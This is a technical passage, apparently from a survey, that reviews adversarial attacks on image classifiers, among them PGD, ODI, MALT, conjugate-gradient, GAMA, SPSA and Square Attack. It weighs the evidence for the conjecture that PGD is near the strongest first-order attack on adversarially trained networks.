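ODI draws its directions at random, without using information about which ones work on a given network. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defences and recorded the random vector *w* used in each successful attack. The successful vectors were not uniformly distributed, and their bias differed between networks. On some networks, successful starts tended to lower the correct class's logit first, as expected. On others they tended to raise it, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these defences mask their gradients.

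Their attack therefore uses its first restart to learn the bias. It adds up the vectors that led to success on any image and keeps only the sign of each class's total. Later restarts draw the correct class's weight at random, usually with its learned sign, set one random class to 0.8 with its learned sign, and leave the other classes random. With 150 steps per image, learned directions beat random ones on all 11 defences, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on seven of them and by up to 2.5 points on the rest. Reversing the learned directions made the attack worse on every defence, by 13 points in one case.

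The attack also varies the number of steps it uses per image. Most attacks give every image the same number, although PGD often needs only a few steps to fool a vulnerable image and uses all of them on a robust one. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network. On robust images, PGD with a fixed step size often enters a cycle, like the pixel in the previous section that alternated between 0.04 and 0.08. Once a perturbation recurs, every later step repeats an earlier one, so the run can stop without changing the result. Stopping there saved up to 96% of the steps, which an attacker could use for new starts.

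Liu and colleagues go further and stop attacking images that merely look difficult to break. At each restart they sort the unbroken images by margin loss and drop those with the lowest loss. The share dropped starts at zero, rises by ten percentage points per restart to 90%, and then rises more slowly to 97%. The remaining images get longer runs. The method relies on a pattern observed in five defences, where the images that eventually broke moved towards the top of the loss ranking as the attack continued. Abandoned images count as robust, so the measured accuracy remains an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

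In one comparison, each attack had 500 steps per image, split into five restarts of 100 steps each. The table shows two CIFAR-10 defences, RLPE and Feature Scatter. Feature Scatter's published robust accuracy was 60.60%.

| Attack, 500 steps per image | RLPE | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, uniform starts | 60.65% | 52.98% |
| PGD aimed at three wrong classes | 60.51% | 50.92% |
| ODI | 59.74% | 38.56% |
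| PGD, learned starts | 59.61% | 38.08% |
| PGD, learned starts, hard images dropped | 59.51% | 36.72% |

Replacing uniform starts with ODI gives most of the improvement, about 0.9 points on RLPE and 14 on Feature Scatter. Learned starts add little. Dropping hard images gains 0.1 points on RLPE and 1.4 on Feature Scatter. Across 47 defences, the full attack always gave a lower measured accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 points on average, and used about a tenth as many forward passes (network evaluations) and a fifth as many backward passes (gradient computations).

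### Choosing among a thousand classes

Aiming at every wrong class takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim only at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. But a class with a higher logit can be harder to reach. In the three-class example, B has the higher logit, but its logit changes so slowly that every pixel would have to move by 0.125 to reach it. C's logit is three times as far behind but changes four times as fast, so reaching C takes only 0.094, which is within the limit of 0.1.

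Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank classes by this ratio. For a linear classifier, they prove that the nearest adversarial example belongs to the class *j* with the smallest value of

$$\frac{z_y-z_j}{\lVert\nabla z_j-\nabla z_y\rVert},$$

where the numerator is the gap to close and the denominator is the speed at which a perturbation can close it. MALT computes this score once, at the original image, for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits. It then attacks the nine with the best scores, using a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The lemma measures distance by Euclidean length, whereas the experiments limited each pixel separately. For such a limit, the exact divisor in a linear model would be the sum of the absolute gradient differences, so the ranking is approximate even before the network's curvature enters.

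On four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet networks, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and usually a few more. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.07 points, and the largest drops were about seven images on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. For two of the extra ImageNet images, the successful target classes had the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Melamed and colleagues also tried ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 on one network, and the accuracy was the same.

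MALT's main gain over AutoAttack is that it uses less compute. It needs 1,900 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack needs 9,727, hence the claim of a fivefold speed-up. But more than half of AutoAttack's passes belong to a search that uses no gradients. If we count only gradient computations, MALT needs 1,000 and AutoAttack needs 1,900, so MALT uses slightly more than half as many.

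Picking a single class can help for a different reason when an attack only lowers the correct class's probability. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied attacks that use a network's scores but not its gradients, and found that attacks of this kind drift between wrong classes without settling on one. Switching early to targeting the leading wrong class raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points on a standard ImageNet network. It didn't help attacks that already used a margin loss, which always pushes up the leading wrong class. It also wouldn't help in the three-class example, where the leader is B.

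### What another restart is worth

The best way to divide a fixed number of steps between longer runs and more starts depends on the network. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, one start of 100 steps did almost as well as ten starts of 20 steps, using half as many steps in total. On the MNIST challenge network, Chiang and colleagues found that lengthening a single run from 100 to 500 steps lowered accuracy only from 92.52% to 91.91%, whereas the leaderboard lists 89.62% for 50 starts of 100 steps. The 50-start attack takes ten times as many steps as the 500-step run, but when the result of each start is that uncertain, lengthening one run is a poor substitute for adding starts.

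Extra steps also soon stop helping PGD because its loss levels off, as it did in the restart experiments. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports that extremely small steps avoid this plateau but give no better results. The number of steps is therefore a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Restarts also add little to an attack whose path already varies a lot. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), five runs of 100 steps and one run of 500 succeeded almost equally often.

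Adding more attacks to a combination also brings smaller and smaller gains. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, started with a strong single attack and added one other attack at a time, testing each pair on ten leading CIFAR-10 defences. The largest improvements came from attacks that target nine wrong classes in turn. They then combined 17 attacks and counted an image as robust only if none of them succeeded. On nine of the ten networks, the last 12 attacks together lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 points, and the final accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's. On the tenth, the last 12 attacks lowered accuracy by 0.51 points, to 67.07%, compared with 68.06% for AutoAttack.

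## Other gradient-based optimizers and how much they gain

Better starting points and target classes don't change the PGD step, which moves a fixed distance in the direction of the current gradient's sign and then clips the result. The 2017 conjecture also covers attackers who use gradients differently, for example by reusing past ones, varying the step size or running a general-purpose solver. On networks trained against PGD, new step rules usually gain about a percentage point or less, while new losses often gain more.

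### Directions that remember earlier steps

Gradient ascent is slow on a ridge, where the loss changes much faster in one direction than in another. Suppose that near a peak the loss is ½(*u*² + 10*v*²) below its maximum, where *u* and *v* are how far two pixels are from their values at the peak. At *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.01, the gradient is (−0.1, −0.1). The best possible step in that direction ends at (0.082, −0.008), where the gradient is (−0.082, 0.082). Ascent keeps zigzagging like this, and each step removes 18% of the remaining distance, so covering 99% of the original distance takes 23 steps.

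The conjugate gradient method, which dates from the 1950s, adds a multiple of the previous direction to the new gradient. If *g* is the gradient and *s* the direction of travel, then

$$s^{t}=g^{t}+\beta^{t}s^{t-1},\qquad \beta^{t}=\frac{-\,g^{t}\cdot y}{s^{t-1}\cdot y},\qquad y=g^{t-1}-g^{t}.$$

In the example, β is 0.67 and the second direction is (−0.149, 0.015), which points exactly at the peak, so the method reaches it in two steps. For a quadratic peak in *n* dimensions, the method needs at most *n* steps, provided every step has the best possible length.

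*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, by Keiichiro Yamamura and colleagues, turns this into an attack called ACG. It moves each pixel by the sign of *s* instead of the sign of *g* and then clips. With this change, the guarantee for quadratic peaks no longer holds. In the example, *g* and *s* have the same signs at the second step, so ACG and PGD would make the same move. If ACG does better on real networks, it must be for a reason other than the textbook one.

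ACG was compared with Auto-PGD (APGD), a stronger baseline than plain PGD. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At preset checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. It also carries over part of the previous move as momentum. ACG uses the same step-size schedule without the momentum.

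Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and APGD on 64 robust networks, using the margin loss and five starts of 100 steps each. ACG broke more images on 63 networks, by 0.14 to 1.18 percentage points on 62 of them and by 6.10 points on the other. On the remaining network, APGD broke 0.21 points more. On about three quarters of the networks, one start of ACG did at least as well as five starts of APGD.

APGD's consecutive points lay closer together than ACG's, and clipping cancelled a larger share of each move, leaving APGD near where it had been. This shows that APGD stayed in one region, but not that it kept returning to the same local maximum. The clearest difference is in the wrong class that each attack pursued. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the leading wrong class changed during the search for 42.47% of images under ACG and 1.36% under APGD. ACG succeeded where APGD failed on 0.68% of images, and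 on 96% of those the two attacks ended up pursuing different classes. Much of ACG's gain thus seems to come from escaping a poor target class, a problem that MultiTargeted solves by trying every class.

On the network with the 6.10-point lead, APGD broke 49.67% of images and ACG 55.77%. Using conjugate directions only while the step was 2ε, and ordinary gradients afterwards, also broke 55.77%. Using ordinary gradients first and conjugate directions afterwards broke 50.85%. A step of 2ε spans the whole cube, so ACG lands on a corner chosen by the signs of *s*, wherever it was before. Flipping a few signs moves those pixels to the opposite face. The conjugate term seems to help by sampling distant corners early on, and hardly at all by climbing ridges.

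### Steps towards a corner and steps of random length

A Frank–Wolfe attack heads for a corner deliberately. At each step it finds the corner that would be best if the loss were linear, which is ε times the sign of the gradient, and moves a fraction γ of the way there:

$$\delta^{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\delta^{t}+\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g^{t}).$$

Each Frank–Wolfe step ends between two points of the cube, so it stays in the cube and the ε limit needs no projection. On the two-pixel linear loss from the first section, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the perturbation goes to (0.05, −0.05), (0.075, −0.075) and (0.0875, −0.0875). The loss rises by 0.15, 0.225 and 0.26, compared with 0.12, 0.24 and 0.30 for PGD with steps of 0.04. Frank–Wolfe is ahead after one step, then falls behind because each step covers only half the remaining distance. If the gradient changes sign for a pixel at the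 upper face, Frank–Wolfe moves the pixel to the middle in one step, while PGD takes three steps to move it past the middle.

This suggests that Frank–Wolfe should suit short attacks, and Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues found that it did in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. With 10 steps their Frank–Wolfe attack was stronger, but with 100 steps they preferred PGD. The difference at 100 steps was small. Of the ten CIFAR-10 defences they tested, PGD steps were stronger on seven and Frank–Wolfe steps on three, never by more than 0.11 points. Frank–Wolfe's advantage in short attacks matters mainly for training, where every extra step adds compute.

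PGD with a fixed step length can get stuck in cycles, which random step lengths address. Chiang and colleagues' attack, WITCHcraft, draws a new step length for every pixel at every step, uniformly between zero and twice the chosen average. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, this lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100. On the MNIST challenge network, it lowered accuracy by 0.84 points with 100 steps and 0.91 with 500.

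Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary PGD could also get part of the CIFAR-10 gain, since tuning its fixed step size made it stronger than it was with Mądry and colleagues' settings. On MNIST, no fixed step size they tried in 40-step runs matched even the worst random-step run. But one random-step run of 500 steps left the model with 91.00% accuracy, which made it a weaker attack than ordinary PGD with 50 starts.

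A badly chosen step can do far more damage than any of these refinements can repair. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked small neural networks that classify phishing pages and network traffic from tables of features, and found PGD weaker than FGSM. That should be hard to manage, since PGD is FGSM repeated. They measured accuracy averaged over limits from 0 to 0.30, where a lower figure means a stronger attack, and varied the step size with ten steps throughout. On the network-traffic data the results were:

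| Attack | Step size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | full limit | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.674 |

Ten steps of the default size, 0.01, add up to 0.10, a third of the largest limit, so for most limits PGD never got near the edge of the cube. Rajhans and Khawarev blame clipping at small limits and wrongly say that the default steps use the full budget at 0.30. Their recommended step, the limit divided by the number of steps, is better but only just large enough, because a feature starting from the original input reaches the edge only if its gradient never changes sign.

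### A term that fades out

Sriramanan and colleagues' attack, GAMA, changes the loss as well as the starting point. Writing *p* for the network's vector of class probabilities, it climbs

$$\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x+\delta)-p_y(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\lVert p(x+\delta)-p(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms are the margin between the leading wrong class and the correct one. The last term grows with any change in the output, regardless of which classes gain. The weight λ decreases steadily to zero during the run, so by the end the attack maximizes only the margin.

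Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the one-variable function 1 − *x*(*x* − 2)(*x* + 1)², which has a local maximum of 1 at *x* = −1 and a global maximum of about 5.8 at *x* = 1.37. Gradient ascent from *x* = −2 stops at the local maximum. Adding (*x* + 2)², the squared distance from the start, removes that local maximum, so ascent continues to about *x* = 1.7. As the added term shrinks to zero, the global maximum moves back to 1.37 and ascent follows it.

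In a network, the gradient of the extra term is a weighted sum of the class probabilities' gradients, with more weight on classes whose probabilities have already moved further. The term therefore amplifies the direction of the first steps, good or bad, somewhat like momentum. In the previous section's three-class example, the attack can reach only class C, and it must lower every pixel to do so. GAMA starts at a random corner of the cube, and with λ = 25, about one start in 80 leans far enough towards C for the extra term to outweigh the gradient towards B. Plain PGD's uniform starts almost never succeed.

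The table compares attacks on a ResNet-50 that Mądry's group trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 and published in its software library. Each attack ran for 100 steps from a single starting point.

| Attack | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | cross-entropy | 53.49% |
| APGD | margin | 52.31% |
| APGD | cross-entropy | 51.78% |
| ACG | margin | 51.57% |
| GAMA, Frank–Wolfe steps | margin with fading term | 50.08% |
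| GAMA, PGD steps | margin with fading term | 50.04% |

With the loss held fixed, conjugate directions gained 0.74 points over APGD. GAMA gained another 1.5 points with ordinary sign steps. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos got a similar benefit in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* by switching between standard losses during a single run. The switching attack beat PGD with any one of those losses on all 25 robust networks they tried. Like ACG, it also visited more distant points.

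### Keeping the limits as constraints

PGD handles the perturbation limit crudely, by stepping outside the cube and clipping. Constrained optimization has more careful methods, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applies one, a solver called PWCF. It estimates the loss's curvature from how the gradient changes between steps, and searches along each direction for a good step length. PWCF uses only loss values and gradients, so the conjecture covers it.

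Thousands of separate pixel limits would slow such a solver down, so Liang and colleagues combine them into a single constraint that the vector of violations must have length zero. They also cap the loss at a value that guarantees a misclassification, because otherwise the solver keeps raising the loss instead of satisfying the limits. The solver runs briefly from ten random starts and continues only from the most promising one. It stops when the solution passes a test for being close to a stationary point, whereas PGD stops after a fixed number of steps.

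On a robust CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.03, the results were close:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 69.44% | 67.71% | 67.33% |
| PWCF | 88.71% | 68.20% | 68.17% |
| APGD and PWCF combined | | | 67.26% |

With cross-entropy, PWCF barely lowered the network's accuracy from its unattacked 90.81%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the growing gradient of cross-entropy, which overwhelms the constraint. With the margin loss, PWCF came within half a point of APGD but took roughly ten times as long. Adding it to APGD lowered accuracy by a further 0.07 points. This small gain is some of the better evidence for the conjecture, because PWCF moves through the cube quite differently from PGD and ought to have found more high peaks if they were common in places that sign steps avoid.

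### 576 attacks from interchangeable parts

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) tested optimizers more systematically by breaking eight known attacks into components. The components were four losses, three ways of reweighting the gradient, three norms, four optimizers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables that keeps pixel values valid. Combining these gives 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

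One study measured the smallest perturbation each attack needed to push accuracy on MNIST below 1%. Among the 192 attacks that step by gradient signs, as attacks under an L-infinity limit do, PGD ranked 49th, with 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the best attack. PGD without its random start ranked 40th, with 0.28, and APGD with a rescaled margin loss ranked 17th, with 0.24.

The perturbation an attack needs to push accuracy below 1% depends on the hardest hundredth of the digits, and Sheatsley and colleagues themselves call this measure crude. Needing a third more than the best attack may therefore be a less serious deficit than it looks. The researchers prefer to compare each attack with a hypothetical one that, at every perturbation size, does as well as the best of the 576 in the study. They score an attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the hypothetical attack's. No single attack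 was best at every size. The hypothetical attack is built only from attacks in the study, so a real attack can come close to it and still miss the true worst case.

The rankings also depended on the setting. For L-infinity limits, the ranking on MNIST carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST but hardly at all to CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also changed the rankings. For L2 limits on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445th on the robust one. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat the rescaled margin loss in 96% of matched comparisons on robust networks, up from about half on ordinary ones. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack works best with the loss that the defender trained on. So there is probably no universally best first-order attack, but PGD could still come close to the best one on a given network.

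### How far plain PGD falls short of AutoAttack

AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, has become the usual test for that second question. The first two attacks run APGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third, FAB, treats the decision boundary as locally flat and looks for the nearest point across it. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust networks, ranks entries by the resulting robust accuracy.

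Sriramanan and colleagues compared AutoAttack with 500-step PGD on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8 brightness levels. The first five networks in the table were trained on essentially one-step attacks, and the last three on attacks of several steps. GAT, Sriramanan and colleagues' own method, trains on one-step GAMA examples.

| Training | PGD, 500 steps | GAMA, 100 steps | AutoAttack | PGD's shortfall |
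|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 34.17% | 33.87% | 33.16% | 1.0 |
| The same, with tuned steps and early stopping | 46.03% | 43.85% | 43.12% | 2.9 |
| One-step, with a penalty on logit differences | 45.79% | 44.06% | 43.72% | 2.1 |
| "Free" training, which reuses gradients | 43.52% | 40.34% | 40.22% | 3.3 |
| GAT | 53.08% | 47.76% | 47.30% | 5.8 |
| PGD | 46.96% | 44.94% | 44.57% | 2.4 |
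| TRADES | 52.16% | 48.95% | 48.75% | 3.4 |
| TRADES with GAMA examples | 53.22% | 49.77% | 49.62% | 3.6 |

Training without PGD doesn't reliably widen the gap. The gap is 1.0 to 5.8 points for the methods that train without PGD and 2.4 to 3.6 for the others. It is largest for GAT and the two versions of TRADES, all of which penalize differences between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. One plausible explanation is that this penalty spreads the probability lost by the correct class over several wrong classes, so the network can have a high cross-entropy loss on an image and still classify it correctly.

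The GAMA column supports this reading. A single GAMA run, with a fifth of PGD's steps, came within 0.8 points of the full ensemble on all eight networks. So gradient attacks, even those using PGD's own sign steps, could find most of what PGD missed once the loss was better suited to the goal. These shortfalls count against the 2017 conjecture if "PGD" there means PGD on cross-entropy, but they mostly don't if it means sign steps with projection on any sensible loss.

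The gap is smaller on the original CIFAR-10 challenge network, where the strongest attacks in the previous section lowered accuracy by only about 1.3 points more than one 100-step run of PGD. Gaps of several points have appeared mostly on networks with unusual training. For example, the network on which ACG beat APGD by 6.10 points was trained to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary.

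AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier built from coupled oscillators with random initial states and trained without adversarial examples. It classified 86.81% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Because the network is random, the attacks averaged gradients over several draws. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts reduced accuracy to 76.10%, and AutoAttack's version for randomized networks reduced it to 76.63%, averaged over five trained copies. Habibi and colleagues then ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, within the same limit of 8 brightness levels, and tested the oscillator network on the resulting images. Its accuracy fell to 70.59%, so the gradient attacks on the network itself had missed errors on at least 5.5% of the test images.

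## Attacks that use more or less than the gradient

An attacker who can compute gradients can also compute the loss, and so can use any attack that needs only loss values. Mądry and colleagues called attackers without gradients "zero order" and expected them to be weaker. Their tests supported this, since their networks kept more than 95% accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10 against images perturbed using other networks.

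Attacks that don't use gradients sometimes beat PGD. The network may have no useful gradients, or the tester may have run PGD badly. Gradient steps may also miss perturbations that another search finds, even when the gradients are useful and PGD is run well. Only this last case would count against the 2017 conjecture.

### Searching with loss values alone

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned an optimization method from 1992 into an attack. The method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), draws *n* random vectors *v*ᵢ whose entries are all +1 or −1. It then measures the loss a small distance *c* away in both directions along each vector and averages:

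$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+c\,v_i)-L(x-c\,v_i)}{2c}\;v_i .$$

The attack steps along this estimate and projects back into the cube, as PGD does. Uesato and colleagues used the margin loss, *c* = 0.01, 8,192 vectors per step and up to 100 steps.

For a linear loss, SPSA's estimate equals the gradient plus random error. With 8,192 random vectors on a CIFAR-10 image, the error in each pixel's slope is still about 60% of a typical slope. One backward pass computes all the slopes exactly, so on a smooth loss SPSA is a slow, noisy version of PGD.

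SPSA has an advantage when the loss is rough. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ + 0.01·cos(1000δ), a steady rise with small ripples. The exact slope is 1 − 10·sin(1000δ), so PGD steps the wrong way at the 47% of points where the slope is negative. SPSA with *c* = 0.01 estimates the slope as 1 + 0.54·sin(1000δ), which is always positive.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without slopes altogether. Their attack is a random search:

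1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by ε at random.
2. Pick a random square and, for each colour channel, set all its pixels to +ε or all to −ε.
3. Keep the change if the margin loss rises, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule.

With the MNIST settings, the squares start 25 pixels wide and end 2 pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small patches. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

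An attack can also escape a bad target class by making large moves. In the three-class example from the section on starting points, the network can be fooled only by lowering nearly every pixel, and PGD almost never does this because the gradient favours class B. A first square of −ε lowers the average pixel by about 0.08. That lifts C's logit from 3 below the correct one to about 0.45 below, closer than B's logit was, so Square Attack keeps the change and continues towards C. A first square of +ε leads to B instead, so about half of all runs should succeed.

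### Networks without useful gradients

Some defences make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three forms of it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation.

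Compressing each image with JPEG before classifying it is a simple example of shattering, because the rounding step has no useful gradient. Uesato and colleagues first attacked an ImageNet network without the compression and passed the resulting images to the defended one, which still classified 15% correctly. Running SPSA on the whole system reduced its accuracy to 0%. They also attacked PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% under transferred images to 10% under SPSA, though they could test only 100 images.

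Gradient attacks can often work against such defences too if they have a usable substitute for the gradient. Athalye and colleagues run the real network forwards but, when computing the gradient, replace the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation, often the identity function. For random defences, they average the gradient over many random draws. Seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

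Finite differences can also fail if the loss is flat over a wider distance than the attack probes. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, whose output is constant within each small region of inputs. A finite-difference attack lowered its accuracy on phishing pages only from 0.981 to an average of 0.980 over the perturbation limits. Square Attack lowered the average to 0.362, using 150 queries per input compared with about 980 for the finite-difference attack.

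These results are outside the 2017 claim. Mądry and colleagues tested ordinary and PGD-trained networks, which have gradients almost everywhere, whereas PGD cannot run on a decision tree.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use gradients, beat white-box attacks, which do.
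- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to fool the network every time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

The oscillator network in the previous section shows the second sign, because images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it more often than direct attacks did. A sign can also result from a tester's mistake. In that section's phishing and network-traffic experiments, FGSM beat PGD only because PGD's steps were too small to reach the edge of the cube.

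### Logit pairing and PGD runs that stop too early

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow introduced a defence that looked like a large advance on ImageNet. Its training loss penalises the distance between the network's logits for an image and for an adversarially perturbed copy of it. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks aimed at random wrong classes with ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

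*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports that, in the defence's own evaluation code, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy was 0.6%, and the attack produced its target class 98.6% of the time. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

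Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that the defence sometimes made it lower and bumpier close to the image. PGD still found a successful perturbation, but it took more steps. They also noted that the training departs from the saddle-point formulation by minimizing the loss on clean images and by building perturbations to reach a chosen wrong class instead of maximizing the loss on the correct one.

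Mosbach and colleagues tested a different released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% against 10 PGD steps, 10.0% against 400 larger steps and 3.6% against 100 restarts of the longer attack. On MNIST, though, adversarial logit pairing kept 88.9% accuracy against 10,000 restarts even when its classification loss used only clean images, about the same as plain PGD training.

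They also compared PGD with SPSA on their MNIST networks, including the two from the section on restarts whose logit penalties take less computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack on those two networks. In the table below, default PGD takes 40 steps of 0.01, and tuned PGD takes 200 steps of about 0.2.

| MNIST network | Default PGD | SPSA | Tuned PGD, 1 start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts | Square Attack, 1 run |
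|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Trained against PGD | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% | not tested |

SPSA beat default PGD on all three networks, but a single run of tuned PGD beat SPSA on all three. SPSA's wins therefore show only that PGD's default settings were poor, and they don't count as the second warning sign.

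Square Attack's results are harder to dismiss. On the first two networks, one run of 20,000 loss evaluations did about as well as 10,000 PGD runs of 200 steps, which use two million gradients. A first-order attacker could have run Square Attack, so these networks are counterexamples to any version of the conjecture that covers every differentiable network. They are weaker evidence about PGD-trained networks, because neither of the two training methods uses adversarial examples.

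Experienced researchers have also published evaluations that ran PGD badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) re-examined an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions. The original test ran PGD for 10 steps of ε/10, the barely sufficient step size discussed in the previous section, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 was 48%. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different gradient attack lowered it to 0%.

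### Choosing an objective that suits the defence

Tramèr and colleagues broke or weakened all thirteen defences they studied, almost all of which had already faced attacks designed for them. They found that many of the original tests optimized a loss that was a poor measure of attack success. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack that optimizes an inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimizer.

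In one defence, the network learns a target vector for each class and predicts the class whose vector is nearest to its output. Cross-entropy is a poor attack loss for this decision rule, so Tramèr and colleagues ran gradient steps directly on the distance to the target vectors, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5%.

Another defence adds one detector per class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class flags it. The original attack targeted all the detectors at once, which is harder than necessary. Aiming at each wrong class in turn, and fooling only that class's detector, lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

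In most of these cases, the successful attack was ordinary gradient descent on a better objective. The attack on k-winners-take-all was an exception. This defence keeps only the *k* largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch activations on and off and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated slopes by finite differences, with 20,000 small perturbations per step, and cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 0.16%.

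They conclude that no automatic attack can replace this kind of tailoring. AutoAttack, for example, only partly broke two defences that their own attacks broke completely. They also propose an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which says that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. The three-pixel loss described earlier had already shown that PGD is not universal across all networks. Neither result settles whether PGD is close to the best attack on networks trained against it with a sensible loss.

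### Attacks on networks trained against PGD

On CIFAR-10, results from gradient-free attacks support the conjecture. Uesato and colleagues measured a PGD-trained network's accuracy at 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on two of the 1,000 images tested. A more robust network, trained partly on unlabelled images in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. On both networks, the two attacks reached similar margins on most images.

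This is useful evidence because SPSA averages over a region around each point, so rough loss surfaces don't mislead it the way they can mislead PGD. If small ripples had been hiding many adversarial examples from PGD, SPSA should have found some of them. It is weaker evidence about distant high peaks, since both methods follow a local slope.

The MNIST results are less reassuring, and include a small counterexample to the claim that gradient attacks are the strongest. On Mądry and colleagues' challenge network, 50 runs of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best gradient attack. Each attack used about a million steps per digit. But on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, Square Attack left 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack at the time, so it fooled about 75 more of the 10,000 digits.

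The gap is much larger when the attacker uses a different perturbation set from the one used in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained for ε = 0.3 per pixel, but limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead. A length of 2.5 is enough to turn six black pixels white.

| Limit on length | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack, 1 run |
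|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
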